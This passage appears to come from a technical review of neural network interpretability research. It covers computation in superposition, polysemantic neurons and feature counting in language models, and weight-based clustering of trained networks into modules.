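There are about fifty times as many ANDs as neurons, and each neuron contributes to about 1,200 of them. Random sharing works because an unrelated feature connects to only a few of the neurons that compute a given pair's AND. By chance, a few pairs will have too few neurons or too much overlap with a third feature. The proof therefore increases the width by logarithmic factors, which makes the error small for every pair at once.

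Those factors can be large. When each input has its own coordinate, the proof gives a width of order $\log^8 n / \varepsilon^2$ for a maximum error of $\varepsilon$. Shi and colleagues point out that $\log^8 n$ (to base 2) is about 25 billion for a million features. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times the number of pairs. The formula leaves out constant factors and may be far from tight, but it does not guarantee a saving at that size.

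Hänni and colleagues prove that a single layer needs only about $\sqrt n$ neurons at a fixed error, up to logarithmic factors, when its inputs are themselves in superposition. Their abstract gives a larger width, about $n^{2/3}$, which matches the width their method needs to clean up errors between layers. For a million features, these widths are 1,000 and 10,000 neurons, ignoring the logarithmic factors.

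They also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already contains every pairwise AND. For each pair, a suitable readout adds the neurons on which the two features have weights of the same sign and subtracts the others. Training might therefore need to learn only the readouts. But this also means that finding an AND in a network's activations is weak evidence that the network uses it, and a researcher could mistake an AND that random weights happen to produce for the output of a module.

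### Errors from one layer to the next

A readout of 0.05 instead of 0 does little harm at the end of a network, but in the middle, later layers compute with the error and add their own, so the total error can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues also show that separating active features from inactive ones isn't enough for later computation. In their example, a linear readout can separate two features perfectly, but no further layer can make their AND separable. They therefore require every readout to stay within $\varepsilon$ of the correct 0 or 1.

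To keep the errors small, they put an error-correcting layer after each computing layer. Binary features make this possible because the correct value is always 0 or 1. Two ReLUs can round a number, for example:

$$r(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(x - \tfrac14\right) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(x - \tfrac34\right).$$

This function returns 0 for anything below 1/4 and 1 for anything above 3/4, so 0.05 becomes 0 and 1.05 becomes 1. The layer has too few neurons to round every feature separately, so it rounds combinations of features with random weights of −1, 0 or 1. This works if a layer of width $m$ carries at most about $m^{1.5}$ features.

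Alternating the two kinds of layer gives their main result. A network of width $m$ can emulate a logical circuit of width $m^{1.5}$, up to logarithmic factors, if few of the circuit's values are active at any stage. The network needs twice the circuit's depth and may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. A network of width 10,000 could emulate a circuit with about a million gates in each layer.

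The full formula for the width is $n^{2/3}k^2$, where $n$ is now the circuit's width and $k$ is the number of active values, so the result depends heavily on sparsity. For a million gates per layer, the formula gives 90,000 neurons with three active values and a million, or one per gate, with ten. Shi and colleagues caution that the argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

Rounding wouldn't work for a feature such as brightness, where 0.05 may be a real value. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real networks probably have continuous features, and consider it an open question whether a significant share of features is sparse.

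### Why computing costs more than storing

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how few neurons a network needs to compute many features. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any list of $g$ pairwise ANDs, in any order, given suitable weights. A million ANDs have 1,000,000! possible orders, and each order is a different task that needs different weights. Telling the orders apart takes about 18.5 million bits. If each weight holds one bit, a square weight matrix needs about 4,300 rows.

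In general, the weights must hold at least on the order of $g \log g$ bits. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, this requires at least on the order of $\sqrt{g \log g}$ neurons. The bound on bits doesn't depend on the activation function or the wiring, and it holds even if the network gets a fixed share of the test inputs wrong.

Storing $g$ sparse features takes only on the order of $\log g$ dimensions, because random directions are good enough and any feature can have any direction. But a computation combines particular features, and the weights have to specify which ones. The number of functions a layer can compute therefore grows only roughly with the square of its width, while the number of features it can store grows exponentially.

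Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the limit, with about $\sqrt{g}\,\log g$ neurons. It computes the ANDs exactly, so researchers can chain any number of such networks without accumulating error. The network routes each input that affects few outputs into shared channels that belong to those outputs, and uses other techniques for inputs that affect many. The design assumes that only a few inputs are active at once. Allowing $k$ active inputs adds a factor of about $k2^k \log n$, which for ten active inputs exceeds 10,000 even before the logarithm.

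The lower bound applies to an architecture that must handle any list of pairs. Hänni and colleagues' single layer computes the ANDs of all roughly $n^2/2$ pairs with about $\sqrt n$ neurons, which doesn't contradict the bound. Shi and colleagues explain that "every pair" is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute. The next layer has to choose which ANDs to use, and its weights can also hold only a limited amount of information. By the same reasoning, a network could compute many functions with few weights if the functions follow a regular pattern.

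### Packing whole networks into one

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the idea from AND gates, which are very small modules, to entire networks. They pack $T$ small networks that do unrelated tasks into one large network with fewer neurons than the small ones have in total. At most $k$ of the small networks are active on any one input.

Each small network gets a random subspace of the large network's residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Each small neuron has copies in several of the large network's neurons, and every large neuron holds copies from many small networks. The large network recovers a small neuron's value by averaging its copies. If a neuron has five copies and another active network disturbs one of them, the average is off by only a fifth of the disturbance.

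Bushnaq and Mendel concluded that if each small network has $P$ parameters, the large one needs about $kTP$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors. The number of small networks it can hold therefore depends on how many weights it has. If each small network had its own neurons, the number of neurons would set the limit.

Their calculation of how errors spread through several layers was wrong. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) showed that errors in the original design would grow too fast, and changed the design to fix this. The main source of error is leakage from active networks into inactive ones, which returns to the active networks as noise in the next layer. An inactive network has activations of zero, but its weights can still pass on noise. The new design blocks most of this noise by keeping neurons that serve only inactive networks on the flat part of the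 ReLU, where small disturbances have no effect.

For a large network of width $m$ and small networks of width $d$, the corrected limit is

$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{m^2}{k^2 d^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. With $m = 10{,}000$, $d = 10$ and $k = 5$, this gives 40,000 small networks. If each had its own neurons, only 1,000 would fit.

Each small network is a module by construction, yet none has a neuron to itself. Whether deleting neurons can still isolate a job depends on how many small networks the job uses. With $m = 10{,}000$ and $d = 10$ again, 3,000 small networks and five copies of each small neuron, each large neuron serves about 15 networks. One small network uses 50 neurons in each layer, and deleting all 50 destroys it. About 75 other networks lose one of the five copies of each of their small neurons, and the rest lose nothing. A researcher who knew the layout could therefore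 remove this module with little damage to the others. A job such as translation might be made up of 1,000 small networks, which together would use nearly every neuron in the layer, so deleting those neurons would destroy the other networks too.

In both cases, the weights stay separable because every weight matrix in the large network is a sum with one term for each small network. Subtracting the 1,000 terms for translation would leave the weights of the other 2,000 small networks unchanged. Parameter decomposition methods try to recover such a sum from a trained network without knowing its terms in advance. Bushnaq and Mendel describe this separability as an absence of superposition in parameter space, because a network cannot hold more distinct operations than it has parameters.

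The construction also allows modules that are hard to recognize as lists of features. A small network can represent information in any way inside its subspace, and does not need sparse features or one direction per feature. It can also spread its computation over several layers of the large network, so a researcher who looks at one layer may see only intermediate results. If one small network takes its input from another, whether to count them as one module or two is a matter of choice.

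*Circuits in Superposition 2* predicts that each circuit in a real network will use only a small share of a layer's neurons, because any neuron that passes on a signal also passes on noise. Linsefors expects this to hold for almost any design that computes in superposition over several layers. She trained toy networks with one computational layer and found no such pattern, but it appeared when she added noise to the inputs to imitate a later layer. She describes this evidence as very preliminary.

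*Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tested the scheme by setting a network's weights by hand to perform many different rotations of two-dimensional inputs. According to a comment below the post, the updated scheme works when $T(d/m)^2$ is below 0.004, which leaves little room for superposition in a network that fits on a laptop. For a layer to hold twice as many neurons from the small networks as it has itself, it must be at least 500 times as wide as each small network. Language models have layers thousands of neurons wide, so at this ratio they could fit only very narrow circuits.

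### The compressed-computation dispute

People chose the weights in all of these designs. In 2025 Braun and colleagues seemed to have found a small network that learned to compute in superposition. It had 100 inputs and only 50 ReLU neurons, and for each input $x_i$ it had to return $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. A residual connection, which carries the input around the neurons, supplied the $x_i$, so the neurons had to compute the 100 ReLU functions. They had built the network as a test case for parameter decomposition and called its task compressed computation.

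The obvious solution without sharing neurons is to compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the other 50. Active inputs fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so ignoring a function gives an average squared error of 1/6 whenever its input is active. Averaged over all 100 functions, the naive loss is 1/12, or about 0.0833. The trained network did better when inputs were sparse, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

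Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to a side effect of the architecture. Before the inputs reach the neurons, the network places them along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. These directions overlap slightly, so the residual connection returns each input with small amounts of the others mixed in. The neurons have to correct for this. Their real target is therefore

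$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ contains the overlaps. The second term is linear, and fitting it doesn't require computing any extra ReLU functions.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on this target and reproduced the original results. When they set $M$ to zero, the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. They also trained a network with the mixing term and then continued training without it, and its loss went straight back to the naive level. If the network had learned to compute 100 ReLU functions, it should have kept its advantage. The loss fell as they made the mixing stronger, until the entries of $M$ reached about 0.03, and then rose again. The neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 directions in which $M$ was strongest.

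This is good evidence that the mixing term produced the gain, though it doesn't fully explain the network. Shi and colleagues note that the results come from single training runs without error bars. The naive loss of 0.0833 is exact only without mixing, and Bhagat and colleagues didn't calculate an adjusted figure. They also built weights by hand from $M$ alone, and these weights beat the naive loss but not the trained network.

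### Training on the fourth power of the error

Heimersheim, the senior author of that study, soon helped find a version of the task that does seem to produce sharing. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. With the usual squared error, the network again computed half the functions and ignored the rest. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it computed all 100 about equally well.

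The fourth power favors sharing because it gives small errors much less weight than squaring does. Suppose an active feature has the value 1, and sharing makes its output 0.2 too low and causes false signals of 0.1 in 50 other outputs. The squared errors add up to 0.54. The naive solution has an error of 1 for half the features and none for the other half, so its average squared error is 0.5, slightly lower than the total for sharing. With fourth powers, the total for sharing falls to 0.0066, while the naive solution's average is still 0.5.

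Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the network does it. Each feature activates its own combination of five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. The output layer identifies each feature by its combination. To test this, they moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, for every pair of features that activate the same number of neurons. The strongest output was always the second feature.

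They then rebuilt the network with three adjustable numbers: one input weight for the neurons in a feature's combination, one for all other neurons, and the strength of the readout. With the learned combinations, this version had 1.13 times the trained network's loss. The naive solution had about 28 times that loss. Combinations they designed themselves worked about as well as the learned ones, as long as they kept the overlaps small.

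Deleting any one neuron in this network affects at least ten functions, but the boundaries between functions are easy to describe once the combinations are known. This makes the network a useful test case for methods that look for hidden modules.

However, the sharing depends on the loss. It appeared with every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, but not with squared error. Language models are trained with a different loss, which is lower when they assign higher probability to the correct next word, so this experiment doesn't show whether their training favors sharing.

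Other small networks have also learned shared computation. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and colleagues trained two-layer networks on pairwise ANDs in 2025 and found signs of the routing that Adler and Shavit had designed. In 2026 Gibson trained a one-layer network to identify which inputs were active, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report that it also learned a binary code. But training doesn't always produce the solutions in the proofs, which mostly rely on sparse weights. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a toy model of computing every pairwise AND.

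None of these trained networks has more than two layers. Linsefors and Bushnaq found that noise appears from the second layer onward, so a network with only one computing layer doesn't need the error correction that the deep constructions depend on. Their definition of computation in superposition requires several layers, so the network trained on the fourth power of the error would not meet it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether deeper networks would learn to share neurons in the same way or develop anything like an error-correcting layer.

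## Testing the toy models' predictions in language models

Researchers can test six predictions from the toy models in language models. Many neurons should be polysemantic, and each of these should respond strongly to one main feature and weakly to several others. A layer should hold more recoverable features than it has dimensions. Frequent or important features should get more of the space than rare ones, and features that rarely occur together should share dimensions. The feature directions may also form regular shapes, such as opposite pairs or pentagons.

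Researchers can check these predictions in a toy model by reading its weights, but they have no list of a language model's features. Every test in a language model therefore uses a substitute for that list, and the result can depend on which substitute is used. Examples include descriptions of what activates a neuron, the tokens in the model's vocabulary, and directions that another network has learned from the activations.

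### Neurons with several meanings

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tried to explain every neuron in a version of GPT-2, one of the company's early language models. GPT-4 read text that activated a neuron and wrote a short description of what activated it. The researchers tested how well the description alone could predict the neuron's activations. The descriptions accounted for more than half the variance in activations for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7 percent. This result is consistent with widespread polysemanticity, because a short description will often miss some of a polysemantic neuron's unrelated features. But GPT-4 may also have described some monosemantic neurons badly, so the other 98 percent may not all be polysemantic.

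In the same year, Gurnee and colleagues started from the features instead. They chose properties of text, such as its language, and trained simple classifiers called sparse probes to detect them, limiting each probe to a few neurons. If a probe with one neuron does nearly as well as a probe with many, that neuron is nearly dedicated to the feature. They found features in early layers that needed combinations of polysemantic neurons, and neurons in middle layers that seemed dedicated to one kind of context. The toy networks with ten features and five neurons had a similar mixture of shared and dedicated neurons.

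Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) allow each neuron several descriptions in *NeuronScope*. GPT-4o writes a broad description from the text that activates a neuron most strongly, then splits the description into separate conditions. An algorithm groups similar conditions, and each group counts as one meaning. Neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 meanings in four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

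These averages cover only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer. A neuron that serves several features has more occasions to fire, so the sample may favor polysemantic neurons. The meanings listed for a neuron can also be related. One Llama neuron responds to the names of American college towns such as Corvallis and Stillwater. *NeuronScope* lists three meanings for it: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and towns in general. Most people would probably call these one feature. The descriptions also predict activations only roughly. In Llama, the average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.39 to 0.52, and a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variance.

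The same study imperfectly tests the second prediction. In the toy network that computed absolute values, a neuron's strongest activations nearly all came from one feature. *NeuronScope* finds several meanings among the strongest activations, which counts against the prediction unless the meanings are variants of one feature, as with the college towns. It doesn't examine weak activations, where the toy models predict most of the mixing. A better test would sample text at every level of activation and check whether the features become more mixed as activation falls.

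### Measuring polysemanticity without descriptions

Whether two meanings are related is partly a matter of choice. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs, which is monosemantic if the feature is "mammal" and polysemantic if each species is a feature. The study therefore compares populations of neurons on numerical measures of selectivity instead of sorting them into two fixed classes.

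*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses one such measure, computed from the weights alone. A neuron's output weights give each token a score for how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses it. If a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest lie near zero, the distribution has high kurtosis, which suggests that the neuron promotes one narrow concept. Earlier researchers had linked some neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B to single concepts. The median neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95 percent in OLMo.

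On this measure, only a small share of a layer's neurons are as specialized as the typical concept neuron. The comparison is partly circular, because the concept neurons also stood out for clear patterns in their token scores. But removing the concept neurons makes the models worse at producing knowledge about the corresponding concepts, so at least some concepts depend on a few specialized neurons.

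A neuron can also look polysemantic because two concepts share a word. If it fires for both a financial bank and a river bank, by a standard measure it responds to two unrelated concepts, though it may simply respond to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested for this using 407 ambiguous words and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared pairs of sentences that shared a word but not its meaning with pairs that shared a meaning but used different words. In all nine, neuron activations were more similar when the sentences shared the word than when they shared the meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning.

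The effect is weaker in later layers, where the model has had more context to determine which meaning applies. Ait Hou and Hwa express the excess from shared words as a fraction of the range from sentences that share both word and meaning to sentences that share neither. In GPT-2, this fraction falls from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers.

When they applied standard scores to these sentences, about 57 percent of the input pairs that activated a flagged neuron shared a word, though this figure applies only to inputs with ambiguous words. A deliberately conservative correction for this effect reclassified between 6.5 and 10.4 percent of the GPT-2 neurons that the scores had flagged as polysemantic. Shared words therefore inflate the evidence for polysemantic neurons but do not account for all of it.

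Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for neurons that respond to only one meaning of a word, and found that fewer than 1 percent of neurons do so strongly. In GPT-2, they replaced the activations of such neurons with their averages and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Replacing the activations of neurons for the first meaning raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that meaning and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Doing the same for the second meaning raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that meaning and by 0.10 on the others.

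This resembles a double dissociation between two meanings of a word, but half of the evidence is weak. Replacing the same number of random neurons lowered perplexity on the first set of sentences by 0.64, more than the 0.55 change from replacing the selected neurons. In the other half, the change of 2.62 was much larger than any change from replacing random neurons.

### Overlap between tokens

Polysemantic neurons alone can't show that a layer holds more features than dimensions, because they also appear when features are rotated relative to the neurons. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured overlap directly by using a known list of features, the tokens in a model's vocabulary. The final layer of a language model has one vector for each token, and the model scores a token by taking the dot product of that vector with the last activation vector.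 With more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, the token vectors must overlap unless many of them are zero. Liu and colleagues found no zero vectors in the models they examined.

This confirms the prediction for tokens, but the result was almost guaranteed, because a model has to score every token in its vocabulary and training therefore favors giving each one a direction. It provides little evidence about features such as "the text is in French" in the middle layers, where most of the computation takes place.

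Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to explain neural scaling laws, the regular fall in a language model's loss as the model grows. They trained the storage model on features of unequal frequency, with the $i$-th most common appearing in proportion to $1/i^\alpha$. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. Under stronger weight decay, a network of width $m$ stored roughly the $m$ most common features and dropped the rest, so the loss depended on how often the dropped features appeared. If $\alpha = 1.2$, this loss falls as $1/m^{0.2}$, and doubling the width lowers it by only 13 percent.

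When they weakened or reversed the weight decay, the network stored nearly all the features in overlapping directions. The loss then fell roughly as $1/m$, so doubling the width halved it. The reason is geometric. For $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least

$$\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)},$$

which is close to $1/m$ when $d$ is much larger than $m$. Since the interference error grows with the squared overlap, it also falls as $1/m$. The rule holds for a wide range of frequency distributions, but when $\alpha$ is above about 1.5, the loss falls faster. Tokens in real text have an $\alpha$ close to 1.

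They then examined four families of language models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. The models ranged from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as $1/m$, although the data were too noisy for them to fit a line. They also fitted the models' loss to the formula

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + L_0,$$

where $L_0$ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on size, with a separate value for each combination of model family and dataset. The fitted exponent $a$ was $0.91 \pm 0.04$, close to the predicted 1. At that value, doubling the width removes about 47 percent of the first term.

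Neither result is strong evidence that superposition causes the scaling law. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so an untrained output layer would show the same trend. Wider models usually have more layers too, so the fit of the loss to width alone may partly reflect the benefit of extra depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layers contribute to the loss and suggest that this contribution may fall at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues conclude that the fits support an empirical connection, but that its mechanism has yet to be established.

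The toy model needed weak or reversed weight decay to reach strong superposition, while the language models reached it without any such adjustment. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models' different losses are responsible, since a language model can lower the score of an unlikely token by giving it a direction that points away from the others.

As in the networks of Guo and colleagues, the most common features in this toy model overlapped the least. The published averages for language models combine common and rare tokens, so they don't show whether common features overlap less there too. Researchers could easily test this by sorting the tokens by frequency and comparing their overlaps, since the weights of all four model families are public. The test would still cover only tokens and the final layer.

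### Counting features inside a layer

Middle layers have no ready-made list of features, so researchers most often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE is a network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If each dictionary entry were one feature, a researcher could count the entries and compare the total with the number of dimensions. But this count would give every entry equal weight, even though some are active far more than others.

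Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, therefore weight the entries by how much the layer uses them. If entry $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the total activation in the dictionary, the number of effective features is

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Four entries with equal shares count as four effective features. If one entry has 70 percent of the activation and the other three have 10 percent each, $F$ is about 2.6. Their measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons or dimensions in the layer. A value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than it can keep separate.

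They first tested the measure on 100 toy models that stored 20 features in five neurons. Its values correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the true weights. They also tested small networks that reverse or sort short sequences. As they compressed these networks into fewer dimensions, the measure rose to about 1, and performance collapsed when they compressed them further. The toy models predict this pattern for features that are active on most inputs.

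Another experiment separated superposition from polysemanticity. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off neurons, encourages a network to spread each feature over several neurons. This can make neurons more polysemantic, but Bereska and colleagues found up to 50 percent fewer effective features with dropout. They suggest that the extra copies take up space that would otherwise hold other features.

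Their main language-model test used Pythia-70M, a small research model. The SAE for the output of one early layer had 32,768 dictionary entries, about 21,000 of which were active on the sampled text. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for this layer, but a figure caption gives 10,000, and the difference is unexplained. The output has 512 dimensions, so the ratio of effective features to dimensions is about 11 or 20. $F$ can't exceed the number of active entries, so either value supports the prediction if enough of those entries are real features.

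That condition is hard to check. An SAE may split one feature into several entries, and Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. The SAE's settings also affect the count. In a small network with a limited number of meaningful features, Bereska and colleagues found that as the dictionary grew, the count leveled off if the sparsity penalty was strong enough but kept rising if it was weak. They recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings, not as an absolute count.

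A low value also doesn't rule out superposition. They give the example of 1,000 interpretable features that count as only 50 effective ones because most are rarely active. In a layer with 100 dimensions, the measure would be 0.5, even though 1,000 feature directions must overlap in 100 dimensions. The measure gives little weight to rare features, which the toy models predict will overlap the most.

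### Why the true number is hard to find

The number of features a layer holds also depends on the decoder, so even a complete list of feature directions would not determine it. Shi and colleagues define a packing degree, the number of features per dimension that a chosen type of decoder can recover to a stated accuracy. For two rare features in opposite directions along one dimension, the packing degree is 2 with a ReLU decoder, but 0 with a linear decoder if the decoder must recover more than half of each feature's variance.

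This affects studies that look for features with linear probes. A bound derived by Shi and colleagues implies that if a 1,000-dimensional layer represents 2,000 uncorrelated features of equal variance, any linear readout leaves at least half of their total variance unexplained. A researcher who accepted only features that a linear probe predicts almost perfectly could therefore never find more uncorrelated features than dimensions, even in a network full of superposition.

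Correlated features also make it hard to say how much superposition a model has. Language models appear to place the months of the year around a circle in a plane. A researcher could describe the same activations as twelve features in two dimensions, which is heavy superposition, or as one two-dimensional feature called "month", which involves no superposition.

However, researchers could prove superposition without counting every feature. For the 512-dimensional layer of Pythia-70M, 513 properties of text would be enough. One decoder, chosen in advance, would have to recover each property from new text, and no property could be predictable from the others. This test would not depend on an SAE's dictionary, and its conclusion would apply to features in the middle of the network as well as to tokens.

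### Clusters and circles

The circle of months is one of several arrangements that don't match the toy models' regular shapes. Researchers have also found clusters of related SAE features with similar directions. Shi and colleagues add that some quantities vary along curved surfaces and some concepts occupy several dimensions, though nobody knows how common these arrangements are. Since the exact shapes may be peculiar to very small models, their absence from language models is only weak evidence against superposition.

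The clusters matter more because they concern which features overlap. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on features that occur together, using more realistic correlations. They kept the storage model but replaced its invented features with words. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia, and they trained the model on about 1.6 million blocks.

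With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, because months close together in the calendar also tend to appear together in the text.

Prieto and colleagues explain this by showing that interference can help. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same block, so if their directions overlap, each word strengthens the readout of the other. Overlapping the directions of correlated words also requires smaller weights. A network that gives 10,000 words directions of length about 1 and relies on ReLU to remove the interference has squared weights that add up to about 10,000. A network with 200 dimensions that exploits the correlations as far as possible needs a total of only 200. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, therefore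 favors the second solution.

Whether features overlap with related or unrelated ones also depends on how many dimensions the network has. In the same study, a smaller network was trained on twelve features whose correlations followed a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network reproduced the circle. With six to ten, it placed the features in opposite pairs, as in the original toy models. With twelve, each feature had its own dimension.

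These networks only store words, so they show how clusters might form in a language model but not that they do form this way. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) studies language models themselves, and argues that they use overlap between important features to represent relations between them, rather than keeping those features perpendicular. Its evidence comes from a relatively small set of semantic features that have human ratings for comparison. This evidence and the clusters of SAE features suggest that the storage model's account of sharing is incomplete.

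### Which results bear on modules

Only some of the six predictions help to locate the boundaries of modules:

| Prediction | Evidence in language models | Status | Bearing on modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many polysemantic neurons | 2.2 to 5.5 meanings per frequently active neuron (*NeuronScope*) | Supported, but with no reliable percentage | Boundaries probably don't follow neurons |
| One main feature at high activation | Several meanings among the strongest activations (*NeuronScope*) | Open | Little |
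| More recoverable features than dimensions | Token directions (Liu and colleagues); about 11 or 20 effective features per dimension in one layer (Bereska and colleagues) | Overlap certain for tokens, likely for other features | Some features must overlap, but not necessarily across modules |
| More space for frequent or important features | Some neurons seem dedicated to one context or concept | Largely untested | Common abilities may be easier to separate than rare ones |
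| Sharing among features that rarely occur together | Related features often overlap | Incomplete, and partly contradicted | Decides whether subspaces can separate modules |
| Regular shapes | Clusters and circles | Not confirmed | Little |

The first prediction has the best support and matters for methods that divide a network by its neurons. But even if jobs share neurons, each job could still have its own subspace. Whether subspaces can separate jobs depends on which features overlap, and the evidence about that is much weaker.

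The average overlap that Liu and colleagues measured can't show whether a layer's features are divided into modules with separate subspaces. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and 50,000 features of equal length. If the features spread evenly over the whole space, the average squared overlap is about 0.00098, and nearly every feature overlaps with features used for other jobs. Now suppose the features are instead divided into ten modules, each with 5,000 features in its own 100 dimensions. The average squared overlap is about 0.0098 within a module and zero between modules. Only about one pair in ten falls within a module, so the average over all pairs is again about 0.00098.

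Clusters of related features can easily mislead, because they look more like the second network but may account for only a small part of the total overlap. In the same layer, the squared overlaps of an average feature with all the others must add up to at least 49. Ten close relatives with an overlap of 0.5 each would stand out in a plot, but they contribute only 2.5. The other features must contribute at least 46.5. If those features belong to other jobs, removing one job's subspace will still damage the others.

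A more useful measurement would take the features a model uses for two jobs, such as arithmetic and French, and compare the average squared overlap within each group with the average between the groups. If the overlap between groups were far below $1/m$, the jobs would have nearly separate subspaces. If it were near $1/m$, the groups would overlap about as much as random directions do, and the small overlaps could add up across thousands of features. The result would still depend on having found the right features, and overlap in a single layer can't show whether the jobs also share computation.

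## Clustering the weights of trained networks

Because a network's weights can be read directly and its features cannot, some researchers have looked for modules using only the weights. They treat the network as a graph and divide it into groups of strongly connected neurons. This puts each neuron in a single group, so the method should work poorly when different functions share neurons. It can also work poorly for reasons unrelated to superposition.

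### From weights to groups

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, made every neuron a node of the graph, including the input pixels and the outputs. An edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the connection between them. To score a division into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$, they used the normalized cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \text{rest})}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)} .$$

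Here $W(X_i, \text{rest})$ is the total weight of the edges that leave group $i$. The volume $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ adds up the weights of all edges at each neuron in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice.

If we choose a group at random and then an edge at one of its neurons, with probability proportional to the edge's weight, the n-cut divided by $k$ is the probability that the edge leads out of the group. The n-cut is 0 when no edges connect the groups. It is about 11 for twelve equal groups drawn at random in a uniform network, because eleven twelfths of each group's edge weight goes to other groups.

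Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is too slow for large graphs, so Filan and colleagues used an approximation called spectral clustering. It uses 12 eigenvectors of a matrix built from the edge weights. Each eigenvector has one entry per neuron, so together they give every neuron 12 coordinates. Neurons joined by heavy edges tend to have similar coordinates, and a standard algorithm uses these coordinates to sort the neurons into 12 groups.

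A network with a few large weights and many small ones can have a low n-cut wherever the large weights are. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered each shuffled copy. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 copies, its low n-cut depends on the arrangement of its weights as well as their sizes.

### Small image classifiers

The project's first version, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used only four groups. Untrained networks had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45. Training, followed by pruning (deleting the smallest weights until 90 percent were gone), lowered the average to 2.00 for handwritten digits. The lowest average, for pictures of clothing, was 1.73, so 43 percent of the edge weight still left its group. The paper called the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense", though less so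 than untrained or shuffled ones. Of ten networks trained on small photographs without dropout, five were less clusterable than all 320 of their shuffled versions.

The 2021 networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. With 12 groups, their n-cuts started between 10.2 and 10.4. After training on handwritten digits, the averages were:

| Training | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Edge weight leaving its group |
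|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 83% |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% |
| Dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% |

Each of the 20 networks behind these averages scored lower than all of its shuffled copies. But most of the effect of pruning comes from having fewer weights, since even the shuffled copies of pruned networks score about 9.2. The arrangement of the weights lowers the score by only another 0.3, or 0.9 with dropout. The result also depends on the number of groups. With two groups, none of 40 pruned networks scored lower than all of its shuffled copies, while with four, seven or ten groups nearly all did.

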